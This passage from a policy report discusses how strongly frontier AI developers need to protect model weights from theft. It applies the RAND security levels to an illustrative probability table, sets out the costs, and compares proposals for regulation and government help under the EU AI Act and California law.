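The argument for stronger protection is that if AI makes every class of attacker more capable, a defence designed for criminals will face attackers who perform like states. We can test this using the earlier calculation, which assumed 40 OC2 and 4 OC3 operations a year. Suppose moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the chance of theft from 1 percent to 0.1 percent for an operation that performs like OC3, and from 20 percent to 2 percent for one that performs like OC4. These probabilities are invented too, and the table still leaves out attacks by states.

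| | Chance of at least one theft in a year at SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| OC2 operations perform like OC3 | 36% | 4% |
| OC3 operations also perform like OC4 | 73% | 11% |

In this example, SL4 provides a large margin against both shifts. A developer whose models matter to national security may well need SL5 to stop states, which already have resources such as a thousand staff, a spy inside the company or decades of prepared access. AI doesn't give a lone hacker any of these, so weak attackers add little to the case for SL5, except that they may steal from a developer first and sell or publish what they took.

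A developer worried about weak attackers might not need all of SL4 either. AI could most plausibly raise an attacker from OC3 to OC4 in attacks over the network, so the SL4 measures that matter most are isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing and a list of approved programs. Protection against armed break-ins could wait. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. That would be a serious objection to adopting only part of a level against a state, but it matters less against an attacker who can't easily use other routes. The developer would still need SL3's protection against insiders, because they can easily use those routes.

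Basic security can also be put in place sooner than protection against states. A company can remove unnecessary copies and accounts this month, but it can't get a chip redesigned this year. It makes sense to do the basic work immediately and start on protection against states in parallel, which RAND also advises for anyone who needs to act quickly.

### What would it cost, and who should pay?

Security measures begin to hinder research at SL3. RAND notes that popular software for finding errors in models and studying how they work gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Companies would have to rewrite these tools or move the people who use them to an isolated room. At SL5, researchers' code would need testing and approval before they could try a new idea on the weights.

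Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who rated OpenAI and Anthropic below full SL3, lists network isolation, tighter control of suppliers and less access for staff among the measures the companies need. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports her warning that such measures would slow model improvements and have a real economic cost. Nevo says the market won't produce enough security because a company that accepted this cost alone could fall behind its competitors, and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on the public.

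A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove most of the disadvantage, at least between companies in the same country. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen puts more weight on government help, because agencies have expertise that companies can't buy and classified assessments of foreign hackers.

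The companies' public statements are closer to Rosen's view. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic says that protecting powerful models is a matter of national security that government and industry have to handle together. In March 2025, it had asked the US government to help strengthen security at AI developers, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. In its submission that month, Google preferred standards that the market develops and companies widely adopt.

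Neuberger's and Rosen's proposals fit different security levels. Developers can pay for most of SL3 themselves, so the government could reasonably require it. But they can't vet staff the way an intelligence agency does or test themselves against a state's hidden stock of zero-days, so they couldn't comply with a rule that required SL5 unless the government helped. That help would also make them more dependent on the government. An agency that clears a company's staff or owns its safest data centre could slow the company down by withdrawing its cooperation.

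Existing law does little to define how much protection is enough. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. California's law on frontier AI, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes. Neither law, as passed, names a RAND level or limits how many people may have access. A developer could therefore comply with California's law by publishing a modest plan and following it. In the EU, the protection required depends largely on whether regulators decide that "adequate" means safe from criminals or safe from states.
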